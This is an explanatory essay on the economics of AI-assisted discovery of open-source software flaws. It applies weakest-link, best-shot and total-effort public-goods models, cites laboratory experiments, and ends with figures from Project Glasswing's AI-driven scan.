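# Weakest link, best shot or total effort: the public goods structure of AI-assisted vulnerability discovery

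## Shared code and three ways security efforts combine

Companies, governments and hobbyists build much of their software from the same open-source components. Anyone who finds and fixes a flaw in one of these components protects everyone who uses it, including people who paid nothing for the work. AI systems have made such flaws easy to find. How much safer this makes the average user depends on how the efforts of searchers, maintainers and users combine. Economists have studied this kind of question for decades as a problem of public goods.

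### Components, dependencies and flaws

Open-source software is code that its authors publish under a licence allowing anyone to read, copy, change and reuse it. A component is a piece of code that does a particular job, such as compressing a file or encrypting a connection. A dependency is someone else's component that a program needs to run. Dependencies usually have dependencies of their own, so a developer who adds one may bring in dozens more that nobody on the team chose. The project that writes a component is "upstream", and the products that include it and their users are "downstream". Upstream, one or more maintainers review changes, fix problems and release new versions. Some are paid for this work, and many do it in their spare time.

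Black Duck's *Open Source Security and Risk Analysis* (2026) covers 947 commercial codebases that customers submitted for audit between November 2024 and October 2025, 98% of which contained open-source code. The average application contained 1,180 open-source components, up from 911 a year earlier. Customers order these audits for mergers, regulatory compliance and internal risk checks, so the sample is not random, and Black Duck sells remedies for the problems it counts. Still, the 98% figure is so high that a random sample would probably also show open-source code in most commercial software.

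A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness that an attacker can use. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote with the National Security Agency and partners in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, defines the term to include weaknesses in hardware and configuration as well as software. Products that share a component also share its flaws. The most common flaw in Black Duck's audits appeared in 35% of the codebases. The average codebase held 581 flaws counting every copy, but only 237 distinct ones, because the same faulty component often sits in several places in one product.

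Most publicly known flaws have a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, a standard number and record that lets people refer to a flaw by the same name. CVE counts are a poor measure of how dangerous software is. In early 2024 the team behind the Linux kernel, the operating system's core, gained the authority to issue its own CVE numbers, and kernel-related CVEs went from 290 in 2023 to more than 3,500 in 2024. The count rose because more of the kernel's flaws were recorded, not because the kernel had become twelve times worse.

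### From discovery to installation

Finding a flaw protects nobody until several other people have done their part. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps finders and software makers deal with each other, lists six phases in *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. The OECD's *Encouraging Vulnerability Treatment* (2021) instead divides the work into discovery, handling, management and public disclosure. For an economic argument, only the four stages that take real effort need separating.

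Discovery is the search for flaws, by a person or a program. Triage is then checking whether a report is real, new and serious before anyone starts on a repair. Repair means writing, testing and releasing a fix, or patch. CISA advises developers to look for other flaws of the same class at this stage, so one good report can lead to several repairs. Installation means that the people who run the software put the fix on their own machines. With open-source components this can take more than one step, because a company downstream often has to build the repaired component into its product and ship an update before its customers can install it.

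In CERT/CC's table of roles, the finder discovers the flaw, the vendor validates the report and prepares the patch, and only the deployer, meaning whoever runs the software, can install it. For an open-source component, the maintainers fill the vendor's role. None of them can command the others, so even a finder with enormous resources cannot make a volunteer release a fix or a hospital install one.

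The chain depends mostly on a custom called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maintainer privately first, and publishes the details only after a fix is ready or a deadline has passed. This embargo gives the maintainer time to write and test the fix before attackers hear of the flaw. Its length is a compromise. CISA and its partners warn that a long embargo does not necessarily reduce risk, since attackers may find the flaw themselves, and that an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak. They also advise against silent fixes, which a vendor ships without mentioning the flaw, because users install these far less widely than fixes with a clear description. The agencies wrote their guide for software manufacturers and online services, and they recognise that expectations vary for open-source maintainers. A large company can acknowledge a report within two or three business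 days, the guide's example, but someone who maintains a component at weekends may not be able to.

### Why a fix is nearly a public good and a secret is not

A public good is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, meaning that if one person can have it, everyone can. In *Cybersecurity and Public Goods*, an essay for the Hoover Institution, Rosenzweig sorts familiar goods by these two properties. National defence and clean air have both, while a pair of shoes has neither. Fishing grounds are open to all but are depleted by use. A cinema can turn people away, but one viewer does not use up the film for the next. Rosenzweig groups firewalls with shoes, because a firewall serves its owner, and groups information about threats and vulnerabilities with clean air.

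A published fix to an open-source component comes close to passing both tests for a public good. Copying it takes almost no effort and leaves no less for others, and the licence lets anybody take it. It falls short of a pure public good because it protects only those who install it, and each of them bears the burden of installation, which takes time and sometimes breaks other things.

Public goods attract free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it. A bank that relies on a compression component gains as much from a repair somebody else paid for as from one it paid for itself. Rosenzweig pairs free riding with the less familiar assurance problem, in which people hold back because they expect too few others to join in for the good to exist, so their own contribution would be wasted. Free riders, by contrast, expect the good to exist without their help,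 so the two problems call for different remedies.

Rosenzweig counts vulnerability information as a public good only if someone makes it available, and the holder decides whether that happens. Harvard Kennedy School's *The Vulnerability Economy*, a teaching case, describes how states and criminals buy previously unknown flaws, or "zero-days", from independent researchers to build new cyberweapons, while vendors and security firms seek the same flaws to repair them. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* tells maintainers that finders have incentives not to report, sometimes including cash. A secret flaw is excludable, and it is also rival in a practical sense, because its value to an attacker falls sharply once the maintainer learns of it and users install the repair. A search that finds a hundred flaws therefore adds nothing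 to public security until the finder reports them, and it makes everyone else worse off if the finder sells them to an attacker.

### Sum, minimum and maximum

An aggregation rule determines how separate people's efforts combine into one shared level of a public good. The textbook treatment assumes that the efforts add up. In a 1983 paper, *From weakest-link to best-shot*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer described two other rules.

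Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* retells Hirshleifer's example of Anarchia, an imaginary low-lying island where each resident builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast. If the sea rises above the lowest dyke, the whole island floods, however high the other dykes are. This is the weakest-link rule, under which the smallest effort sets the level of protection for everyone. Under the best-shot rule, the largest single effort sets it. A common illustration, used by Econ Focus, a magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, is defence against asteroids, where one successful interception saves everybody and other countries' failed attempts do no harm. In the ordinary case, called total effort, the sum of everyone's efforts sets the level.

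The three rules entered the study of computer systems largely through Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding*. In that model each person *i* puts in effort *x<sub>i</sub>*, a function *F* combines the efforts into one number, and the probability *P*(*F*) that the system works rises with that number. The rules differ only in *F*. Varian explains them with the walls of a city. The last column of the table shows the value of *F* under each rule for three people whose efforts are 2, 5 and 9.

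| Rule | *F* | The city's defence | Efforts of 2, 5 and 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | sum of all *x<sub>i</sub>* | One wall, whose strength depends on the work of all the builders | 16 |
| Weakest link | smallest *x<sub>i</sub>* | One wall of uneven height, only as good as its lowest point | 2 |
| Best shot | largest *x<sub>i</sub>* | Several walls, of which only the highest matters | 9 |

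Suppose a donor can pay for one more unit of effort. Giving it to the person at 2 raises the total to 17 and the minimum to 3, but leaves the maximum unchanged. Giving it to the person at 9 raises the total to 17 and the maximum to 10, but leaves the minimum unchanged. Anyone deciding where to spend money on security is therefore making an assumption about *F*, knowingly or not. The rules also affect who has reason to contribute.

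The same community can fall under different rules, depending on the situation. Anderson and Moore's 2006 review, *The Economics of Information Security*, illustrates this with a medieval city at war. In a siege where each family guards its own stretch of wall, the outcome depends on the laziest and most cowardly family. If champions settle the dispute by single combat, it depends on the most valiant knight. In a war of attrition, it depends on the sum of all the citizens' efforts.

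The weakest-link rule also holds only to the extent that people cannot protect themselves separately. Brooks objects that a worried resident of Anarchia can build a dyke around all of their own land, including the inland side, so that the neighbour's low dyke no longer matters to them. This takes more dyke in total. On a square island split between two owners, separate protection takes five side-lengths, three for the owner who wants to be independent and two for the other, while a joint dyke around the coast takes four. Software users have similar options. A company that distrusts a neglected component can replace it, keep its own repaired copy, or isolate it so that a break-in goes no further. Each of these costs more than one good repair upstream would, and few companies can do it for a thousand components.

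### Which stage sets the limit

Varian notes that many systems mix the three cases, and Anderson and Moore give software as an example. A program's correctness can depend on the minimum effort, since one careless programmer can introduce a vulnerability, while testing may depend on the sum of everyone's efforts. They conclude that software companies should hire more testers and fewer but more competent programmers.

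The same reasoning applies to the four stages. Discovery may follow best shot if the strongest searcher finds whatever the others would have found, and total effort if each searcher finds something different. Repair within one project seems to depend on total working hours, at least until everything has to wait for the one person who can approve a release. In a product built from hundreds of components, any of which could let an attacker in, the least maintained component may matter most. On a company network, an attacker can use a single machine without the fix to attack all the rest. Someone who correctly believes that best shot governs discovery can therefore still be wrong about what would make users safer, if a different stage is limiting security.

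An invented case makes the point with numbers. A project has 40 flaws. Searchers find 30 of them, the maintainers have time to fix 10, and users install 60% of the fixes. The average user is then rid of 6 flaws:

0.6 × min(30, 10) = 6

| Change to the invented case | Found | Fixed | Flaws the average user is rid of |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 10 | 6 |
| Searchers find all 40 | 40 | 10 | 6 |
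| Users install 90% of fixes | 30 | 10 | 9 |
| Repair capacity doubles to 20 | 30 | 20 | 12 |
| Repair capacity rises to 40 | 30 | 30 | 18 |

More discovery changes nothing here, and doubling the capacity for repair doubles the benefit. In the last row the limit has moved. The maintainers could fix 40 flaws but know of only 30, and from there on better searching pays again. (The minimum in the formula compares stages, not people. It says that a project cannot fix more flaws than it knows about or has time for, which is true whichever aggregation rule holds within each stage.)

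The arithmetic treats all flaws as equally dangerous, but they aren't. If triage works well, a longer list lets the maintainers use their ten fixes on more dangerous flaws, so extra discovery does some good even when they can't fix everything. It can also do harm, because somebody has to read every report, and in a small project that is often the person who would otherwise be writing the fixes. The 20 flaws that searchers have found but nobody has fixed also have to stay secret, and some may leak.

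Three views of AI-assisted discovery follow from the three rules. Few people who hold these views use Hirshleifer's terms, so the labels are an interpretation of their arguments. On the best-shot view, one very capable search of the common code, such as the one Anthropic set out to organise in Project Glasswing, can benefit everyone who relies on that code. On the weakest-link view, attackers target the code that has received the least care, as with the 2021 Log4Shell flaw in a volunteer-run logging component, so further strengthening well-protected code adds little security. On the total-effort view, searchers and repairers each contribute something the others do not, and security grows with the sum of their work.

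Much of the disagreement is about measurable facts. One is the rate of rediscovery, or how often independent searchers find the same flaw. The more their findings overlap, the less each additional search adds to the best one. Another is whether maintainers can triage and repair flaws as fast as AI systems report them, in neglected projects as well as famous ones. The last is the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming public and users installing it. Even if a search finds every flaw and maintainers repair them promptly, users remain exposed for as long as they run the old version.

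## What each rule predicts about free riding

The three rules give companies different reasons to contribute. Under best shot, a company can leave the work to somebody else. Under weakest link, no company can substitute another's effort for its own, and none can fix the problem alone. Varian formalized these intuitions by giving each person a benefit from a working system and a cost of effort, then working out how much each would contribute voluntarily.

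### A model with two companies

Take two companies that depend on the same component. Company *i* gains *v<sub>i</sub>* if the system works, and each unit of its effort *x<sub>i</sub>* costs *c<sub>i</sub>*. Its expected payoff is

*v<sub>i</sub>* · *P*(*F*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>)) − *c<sub>i</sub>* · *x<sub>i</sub>*

where *F* is, as before, the sum, minimum or maximum of the efforts. The probability *P* of a working system rises with *F* by smaller and smaller steps. A company on its own would therefore add effort until the last bit cost as much as it brought in, which happens where *v<sub>i</sub>* · *P*′(*F*) = *c<sub>i</sub>* (*P*′ is the slope of *P*). Call this its solo level. It depends only on the benefit-cost ratio *v<sub>i</sub>*/*c<sub>i</sub>*, and a company with a higher ratio has a higher solo level.

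In a Nash equilibrium, neither company can do better by changing its own effort while the other's stays the same. The useful comparison is with the social optimum, the pair of efforts that maximizes the sum of the two payoffs.

As an example, let *P* = 1 − e<sup>−*F*</sup>, so that each unit of *F* removes 63% of the remaining chance of failure. A working system is worth 12 to company 1 and 8 to company 2, and effort costs each company 1 per unit. With this *P*, each company's solo level is the natural logarithm of its benefit-cost ratio, which is ln 12, or 2.48, for company 1 and ln 8, or 2.08, for company 2. Alone, company 1 would bring the probability of success to 0.917, and company 2 would bring it to 0.875.

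**Total effort.** Suppose company 2 starts by supplying its 2.08. Company 1 wants a total of 2.48, so it adds 0.41. The total is now more than company 2 wants, so company 2 cuts back, company 1 fills the gap, and this repeats until company 1 supplies all 2.48. This is the only equilibrium. Varian shows that in general the agent with the highest benefit-cost ratio does all the work and everyone else free rides. If the ratios are equal, the total is still fixed, but the agents can split it in any way. A small contribution from company 2 would add nothing to security, because company 1 would reduce its own effort by the same amount.

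At the optimum the companies count both benefits, 20 in all, and total effort rises to ln 20, or 3.00, for a success probability of 0.95. The sum of the payoffs rises from 15.85 to 16.00, a gain of only 1%, so with two companies free riding is unfair but not very wasteful. The company with the higher costs may also end up doing the work. If company 2 could supply effort at 0.8 per unit, its ratio of benefit to cost would be 10 against company 1's 12, so company 1 would still do everything, although company 2 could do it for a fifth less.

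Under the **weakest-link** rule, effort beyond the other company's level achieves nothing, so each company matches the other, up to the level it would choose alone. Any equal pair of efforts from zero to ln 8 is an equilibrium. A company that raises its effort alone spends more without raising the minimum, and one that lowers its effort saves less than it loses in expected benefit. The system works with probability 0.875 in the best equilibrium, where both companies supply ln 8, and never works in the worst, where both supply nothing. Because each individual has a veto over the total under this rule, as Hirshleifer (1983) put it, the company with the lowest benefit-cost ratio sets the upper limit on equilibrium effort.

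At the optimum each company supplies ln 10, or 2.30, which gives 0.90. This is lower than the 0.95 under total effort because every increase requires more effort from both companies. Going from ln 8 to ln 10 would make company 1 better off by 0.08 and company 2 worse off by 0.02, so company 1 could compensate company 2 and still gain. Neither company can free ride on the other's work under this rule, but they could get stuck at a low level that neither can raise alone.

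Varian calls the best-shot case equivalent to total effort, with the agent with the highest benefit-cost ratio as the only contributor. That is correct for the optimum, where one company supplies ln 20 and the other nothing, but not for the equilibrium when the companies choose at the same time.

Suppose again that company 2 supplies ln 8, or about 2.08. Company 1 then gets 12 × 0.875 = 10.5 while supplying nothing. Under total effort, adding 0.41 would raise this to 11 − 0.41 = 10.59, and that small gain starts the unravelling described above. Under best shot, an effort of 0.41 adds nothing because it is below company 2's 2.08. Company 1 would have to supply the whole 2.48 itself and would end up with 8.5. So it prefers to free ride, and company 2, with nobody else providing, prefers to keep supplying ln 8. Either company as sole provider is therefore an equilibrium.

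Cornes and Hartley (2006) proved more generally, in *Weak Links, Good Shots and other Public Good Games*, that best shot has one equilibrium for each "potentially active" player. A player is potentially active if its solo level is high enough that all the others would rather free ride on it than provide the good themselves. In the example, company 2 meets this condition if it values the system at 3.44 or more. If it values the system at 3, company 1 would rather do the work itself, so Varian's answer is the only equilibrium.

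| Rule | Equilibrium efforts | Probability of success | Optimal efforts | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Company 1 supplies ln 12, company 2 nothing | 0.917 | ln 20 in total | 0.95 |
| Weakest link | Any equal level from 0 to ln 8 | 0 to 0.875 | ln 10 each | 0.90 |
| Best shot | Company 1 alone supplies ln 12, or company 2 alone supplies ln 8 | 0.917 or 0.875 | ln 20 by one company | 0.95 |

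Because best shot has several equilibria, each large company can reasonably hope that another will pay for a search of shared code, and all of them may wait. If best shot and total effort were equivalent, everybody could predict that whoever had the most to gain relative to cost would pay.

### More companies

Now let *n* identical companies each value the system at 8, with effort costing 1. Under total effort, voluntary contributions still add up to ln 8 for any *n*, because each company considers only its own benefit, while the optimum rises to ln(8*n*). With 100 companies, the failure probability is 1 in 8 under voluntary effort and 1 in 800 at the optimum. Free riding did almost no harm to the pair in the first example, but it does great harm when a component has thousands of users. Best shot gives the same two probabilities, with the added difficulty that any one of the 100 companies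 could be the provider.

Under weakest link, the best equilibrium for identical companies is also the optimum, however many companies there are. A hundred companies get a hundred times the benefit of one, but each increase in their shared level of effort also costs a hundred times as much, so the optimal level stays at ln 8 each. Voluntary effort is therefore enough, provided each company expects all the others to supply it.

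This reassuring result depends on the companies being identical. When costs differ, the cheapest provider sets the level under total effort, and the most expensive one sets it under weakest link. Adding companies makes it likelier that the group contains someone very cheap and someone very expensive. Suppose costs are spread evenly between 1 and 4 and each company, drawn at random, still values the system at 8:

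| Number of companies | Lowest cost, on average | Highest cost, on average | Success under total effort | Success under weakest link (best equilibrium) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 29 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 0.86 | 0.51 |

Varian finds that, in general, systems become more reliable under total effort and less reliable under weakest link as the number of agents grows. The weakest-link optimum depends on the average cost, so in this example it stays at 0.69 while the best equilibrium moves away from it.

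In software, adding agents can affect the same piece of code in two ways, depending on who the agents are. More users of a popular component make it more likely that one of them cares enough to pay for repairs. But if the agents are the maintainers of the many components inside one product, having more of them makes it more likely that one has no time to fix theirs.

### Who moves first

If one company publicly commits to a level before the other chooses, the many weakest-link equilibria shrink to one. The first company knows that the second will match it up to the second's own solo level, so it has no reason to supply less or more than the lower of the two solo levels. In the example, both supply ln 8, whichever company goes first. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a correction to the 1983 paper of the same title, also places the equilibrium at the top of the range.

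Under total effort, the company that moves first can free ride. If company 1 goes first, it can commit to doing nothing. Company 2 then supplies ln 8, and company 1 gets 10.5 instead of the 8.5 it would get as the provider. The probability of success falls from 0.917 to 0.875. If company 2 goes first, it also does nothing, company 1 supplies ln 12, and the probability stays at 0.917. Sequential choice can therefore lower security under total effort but never raise it, and Varian advises having the agent with the lower benefit-cost ratio go first. The same two outcomes follow under best shot, so Varian's equivalence does hold here.

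A large company that announces early that it won't fund a component may push the cost onto a smaller user who will buy less security. The announcement has to be believable, because if the smaller user suspects that the large company will step in after all, it has no reason to pay.

Contributing in sequence also requires that people know each other's costs well enough to predict how others will respond. *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* (Barbieri and Malueg) models a weakest-link problem in which each participant knows only their own cost. Several equilibria exist even when the participants look identical beforehand, and the best of them is still inefficient. Maintainers and companies are usually in this position, since few outsiders know how much spare time a volunteer has.

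### Rules between the extremes

Arce and Sandler (2001) argue in *Transnational public goods* that milder versions of weakest link and best shot, which they call weaker-link and better-shot goods, are common. Their examples range from dykes to computer viruses. In a weaker-link case, the lowest effort counts most, but others can partly make up for it, as when a company isolates a badly maintained component.

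Hirshleifer's 1985 correction gives a simple way to write such a rule, as a weighted sum in which the weights decline from the smallest effort to the largest. The result is the plain sum if every weight is 1, and the minimum if the smallest effort has weight 1 and the rest have 0. For efforts of 2, 5 and 9, weights of 1, ½ and ¼ give 6.75, between the minimum of 2 and the sum of 16.

Cornes and Hartley use a formula that covers all three rules:

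*G* = (*g*<sub>1</sub><sup>ρ</sup> + *g*<sub>2</sub><sup>ρ</sup> + … + *g<sub>n</sub>*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Here *g<sub>i</sub>* is person *i*'s contribution, *G* is the shared level and ρ is a number that sets the rule. At ρ = 1, *G* is the sum of the contributions. *G* approaches the smallest contribution as ρ approaches minus infinity, and the largest as ρ approaches plus infinity.

On the weaker-link side there is only one equilibrium, whereas the pure weakest link has infinitely many. Cornes and Hartley show that as the rule approaches the pure minimum, this single equilibrium need not approach the best weakest-link one. In a version of their example, each person divides an income of 12 between private spending and the public good, and cares about the product of the two. Under pure weakest link, everyone contributes 6 in the best equilibrium. Just short of pure weakest link, everyone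 contributes about 12/(*n* + 1) in the only equilibrium, which is 4 for two people and 1 for eleven.

Under the exact minimum, a person who drops below the others lowers the shared level by the full amount of the drop. If others can compensate even slightly, then with *n* people starting from equal contributions, one person's small change moves the shared level by only about one *n*th of that change. Each person then has an incentive to free ride, because they supply all of their own effort for an *n*th of its effect. The claim that weakest-link problems are free of free riding therefore depends on nobody being able to cover for anybody else.

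Better-shot rules usually have several equilibria, some with more than one contributor. If the rule is close enough to pure best shot, and preferences are as Cornes and Hartley assume, every equilibrium has a single contributor and the equilibria are exactly those of best shot. They also found that a gift of money between players can help both. Suppose two people each have an income of 8 and the same preferences as above. If the first is the only contributor, they give 4, and the payoffs are 16 for the contributor and 32 for the free rider. If the first person instead gives 4 of their income to the second before anyone contributes, incomes become 4 and 12. The only equilibrium then has the second person contributing 6, so nobody has to guess who will provide the good, and the payoffs rise to 24 for the first person and 36 for the second. The first person gains only compared with providing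 the good alone, so someone who expected to free ride would not make the offer.

### What people do in the laboratory

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested all three rules with subjects who chose either in sequence or simultaneously, by sealed bid. Theory predicted the least free riding under weakest link and the most under best shot. When subjects chose in sequence, the results strongly confirmed the predictions for all three rules. With sealed bids, subjects only partly reached the theoretical ideal.

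Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt (2013) point out in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game* that those games had only two players. Three-player groups also do fairly well, but in larger groups contributions typically fall quickly to the minimum.

The standard version of the game shows why. Each player picks a whole number from 1 to 7 and earns 0.6 + 0.2*m* − 0.1*k*, where *k* is their own number and *m* is the lowest number anyone picked. Each player earns 1.3 if everyone picks 7 and 0.7 if everyone picks 1, but a player who picks 7 when somebody else picks 1 earns 0.1. Going up by one always subtracts 0.1 from a player's earnings and adds 0.2 only if all the others are at least as high, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of that is above 50%. With one other player, a player needs to be 50% sure of them. With three others choosing independently, a player needs to be 79% sure of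 each one, and with nine others, 93% sure. Ordinary doubts about several strangers can therefore make the group fail even if nobody is selfish.

Cartwright and colleagues tried to fix this by having one member of a four-player group choose first, in public. Some groups did much better, but most still did badly, whether the leader had volunteered or been picked at random. They attributed the failures more to leaders than to followers. A public first move is weaker in the laboratory than in Varian's two-agent model, where it is enough to solve the problem. With four players, each follower still has to worry about what the other followers will do.

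Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, studied the further difficulty that people may not know how much effort is enough. They put 580 students in Vienna into groups of ten and gave each student 20 tokens. The first ten tokens cost €0.10 each to contribute and the rest €0.50 each. Every contributed token paid €0.05 to each member of the group, and all ten lost €15 if the group missed a threshold. Under the weakest-link rule, every member had to reach the threshold individually. Under the sum rule, the group total had to reach a threshold ten times as high.

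Some groups knew the threshold exactly, while others knew only that it lay in a narrow or a wide range, with every value equally likely. Each student played twice, in different groups, and did not learn the first result before playing again. Before the second round, group members told each other how much they intended to contribute, but these pledges were not binding. The table gives the average chance of reaching the threshold in the second round.

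| Threshold | Weakest link | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Known (15 each, or 150 in total) | 90% | 60% |
| Narrow range (14–16, or 140–160) | 46% | 74% |
| Wide range (10–20, or 100–200) | 15% | 50% |

Equilibrium theory suggested roughly the reverse. Under the sum rule with a wide range, one more token raises the chance of success by about 1 in 101. This is worth €0.15 to the contributor, but the token costs €0.50, so cooperation should collapse. Under weakest link, if the other nine have contributed more, one more token raises the chance by 1 in 11, which is worth €1.36, so people have good reason to keep up with the group.

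A small minority caused the failures under weakest link. Average contributions hardly differed between the known and uncertain thresholds, but with the wide range 5% of students contributed nothing. At that rate, 40% of randomly formed groups of ten would include at least one such student, which is also the share of groups that were certain to fail. Under the sum rule, generous members could make up for those who contributed nothing.

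Pledges helped a great deal. Without them, the success rate for a known threshold was 30% under both rules. With the wide range, it was 2% under weakest link and 37% under the sum.

The weakest-link result is striking, but it comes from only eight to ten groups per condition. The sum result is less secure. Carlsson and colleagues modelled their experiment on earlier ones by Barrett and Dannenberg, who found that a wide range cut success under the sum rule from 80% to 7%. Barrett and Dannenberg's subjects contributed only about half of what they had pledged, while those in Vienna mostly kept their pledges. The earlier subjects also played five practice rounds, in which they could learn how unreliable pledges were. Carlsson and colleagues offer both differences as possible explanations without settling on either.

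Software security resembles the uncertain condition, because nobody knows how much care will keep attackers out of a component. Where security depends on the weakest link, the experiment supports setting a stated minimum, such as "install this release by Friday", rather than making a general call to do more. The comparison is loose, because attackers may still get past people who meet the minimum.

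### When people can protect only themselves

Varian's agents can only decide how much to put into shared protection. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, in *Secure or Insure?*, gave them a second option, self-insurance, which reduces the damage from a successful attack without making the attack any less likely to succeed. Keeping backups is an example. Installing patches is protection. A player's payoff is

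*M* − *pL*(1 − *s*)(1 − *H*) − *be* − *cs*

where *M* is the player's starting wealth, *p* the probability of an attack and *L* the loss it causes. The player chooses a protection level *e* and an insurance level *s*, each between 0 and 1, at unit costs *b* and *c*. *H* combines everyone's protection by one of the rules. Protection benefits the whole group, but insurance benefits only the player who buys it.

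Suppose, for illustration, that the expected loss *pL* is 10, full protection costs 2 and full insurance costs 4.

In their version of total effort, *H* is the average of all protection levels, not the sum. A company in a group of *N* that protects fully reduces its own expected loss by only 10/*N*, so protection is worth its cost of 2 only in groups smaller than five. A hundred companies would all buy insurance at 4 each, although all would be better off if everyone protected at 2 each. Varian's sum fits repairs made upstream, which help each user as much whether ten or ten thousand share them. The average fits the later stage when companies install fixes on their own machines, because each company covers only a small part of the whole.

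Under weakest link, companies that doubt the others will keep up their protection can buy insurance instead. With these figures, everyone keeps protecting if the lowest protection level in the group is above 0.75, and everyone switches to insurance if it is below. Full protection costs every company less, but the larger the group, the more reason each company has to doubt that it will last. If each of the other companies has a 1% chance of dropping its protection altogether, it takes only 23 of them for the chance that at least one does so to exceed 20%, the point at which insurance becomes the better choice. Grossklags and colleagues write that the "slightest rumor" of a defection can bring down a large group.

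Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, let the players differ in their costs and losses. A single company that can insure more cheaply than it can protect is then enough to prevent full protection. It insures instead of protecting, which makes everyone else's protection worthless. Companies with affordable insurance then do the same, and those without are left exposed. In Varian's model, by contrast, the company with the lowest benefit-cost ratio still contributes something. A company that can restore its data from backups overnight, for example, may have little reason to keep its part of a shared system secure, even though another company on the same system holds secrets that no backup can protect.

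Under best shot, one company protecting fully while the rest do nothing is an equilibrium whenever protection costs less than both insurance and the expected loss. The claim in *Secure or Insure?* that no equilibrium includes protection is therefore too strong. If identical companies keep reacting to each other at the same moment, they all protect, then all see that they could free ride, then all stop, but this cycle doesn't rule out the equilibrium. The 2008 paper finds the equilibrium with a single protector for players who differ, but shows that a group starting from random protection levels becomes less likely to reach it as the group grows.

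Best shot is also where Grossklags and colleagues see the most to gain from a central planner. If the expected loss is still 10 and insurance still costs 4, but full protection costs 20, no single company would pay for full protection. A hundred companies acting separately would each buy insurance, for 400 in total, while one company protecting fully would make all of them safe for 20.

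## The case for best shot: one strong search serves everyone

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took on a role much like that of the single protector. It had begun using a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search widely used open-source code for flaws, and had decided not to release the model to the public. In Hirshleifer's terms, the case for such a search is a best-shot argument: if one searcher is good enough, everyone else can leave the searching to it.

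### Why one search could be enough

A flaw needs to be found only once. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. According to Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model built an attack that forged certificates, so a criminal could have run a fake bank website that looked genuine. Once the maintainers had the report, finding the same flaw again would add nothing. One discovery can also stop several attackers at once. OpenAI found a flaw in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla repaired it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest. Five of the six registered Firefox entries were then withdrawn because of the repair, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026).

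Sharing a discovery takes the finder little effort, because a report is just a description and usually a small test case that triggers the flaw. The repair that follows is close to a public good. OpenAI made this argument in an open letter in August 2026, which called on organisations to share tools and verified fixes so that one organisation's work protects many others.

The argument also depends on the best searcher finding most of what the others would have found, which is harder to establish. Suppose a component has 100 flaws, of which a strong searcher finds 80 and a weak one finds 30. If the 80 include all 30, the weak searcher adds nothing and best shot holds exactly. If the two find flaws independently, about 6 of the 30 are new, and ten such weak searchers would together find nearly all of the 20 flaws that the strong one missed.

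If they are, a few well-equipped searchers can serve every user, and free riding wastes nothing, because extra searches would only repeat the work. The one remaining worry is that, in Varian's model, a provider that considers only its own benefit stops too early. AI companies have further reasons to keep searching. They run the same open-source code themselves, and impressive discoveries advertise their models, although the advertising motive favours famous targets.

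### From Project Zero to AI agents

Google has for years paid for searches for software flaws that benefit users everywhere. Its Project Zero team uses skilled attackers' methods to look for flaws and publishes what it learns. Its OSS-Fuzz service tests open-source programs by fuzzing, which means feeding them huge numbers of malformed inputs and recording the crashes. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at the US standards agency NIST and two universities, lists 376 reports from Project Zero between 2019 and 2021 and 23,907 from OSS-Fuzz by 2021.

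Project Zero and Google DeepMind then built Big Sleep, an AI agent that found previously unknown flaws in real software as early as 2024. Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* describes an early batch that included flaws in the media programs FFmpeg and ImageMagick. Big Sleep had made 87 reports by October 2026, far fewer than OSS-Fuzz. Lbath and colleagues date the first agents that could find and confirm flaws without human help to mid-2025, so this ability is older than Mythos Preview. The main change in 2026 was the scale of the search.

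### Project Glasswing

Glasswing combines two kinds of search. Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview, mostly to search their own software. *Introducing Project Glasswing* (Zemlin, 2026) names Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, which Zemlin heads, among the launch partners, and reports that Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of its models. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Only this scan is strictly a best-shot effort, in which one searcher works for everyone. The partner program equips many searchers, whose results add up.

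By May 2026 the open-source scan had produced these figures:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's estimate, all severities | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those 6,202, reviewed by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6% of those reviewed) |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4% of those reviewed) |

Six outside security firms did almost all the reviewing. Anthropic applied the last percentage to all 6,202 and expected nearly 3,900 serious flaws to hold up. Over the same period, the partners found more than ten thousand flaws that they or Anthropic rated high or critical. Cloudflare, an internet company, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them rated high or critical. More of Glasswing's serious discoveries therefore seem to have come from many owners searching their own code than from the central scan.

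Both parts have grown since. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) put the verified total at 129,000 or more in October.

### Firefox

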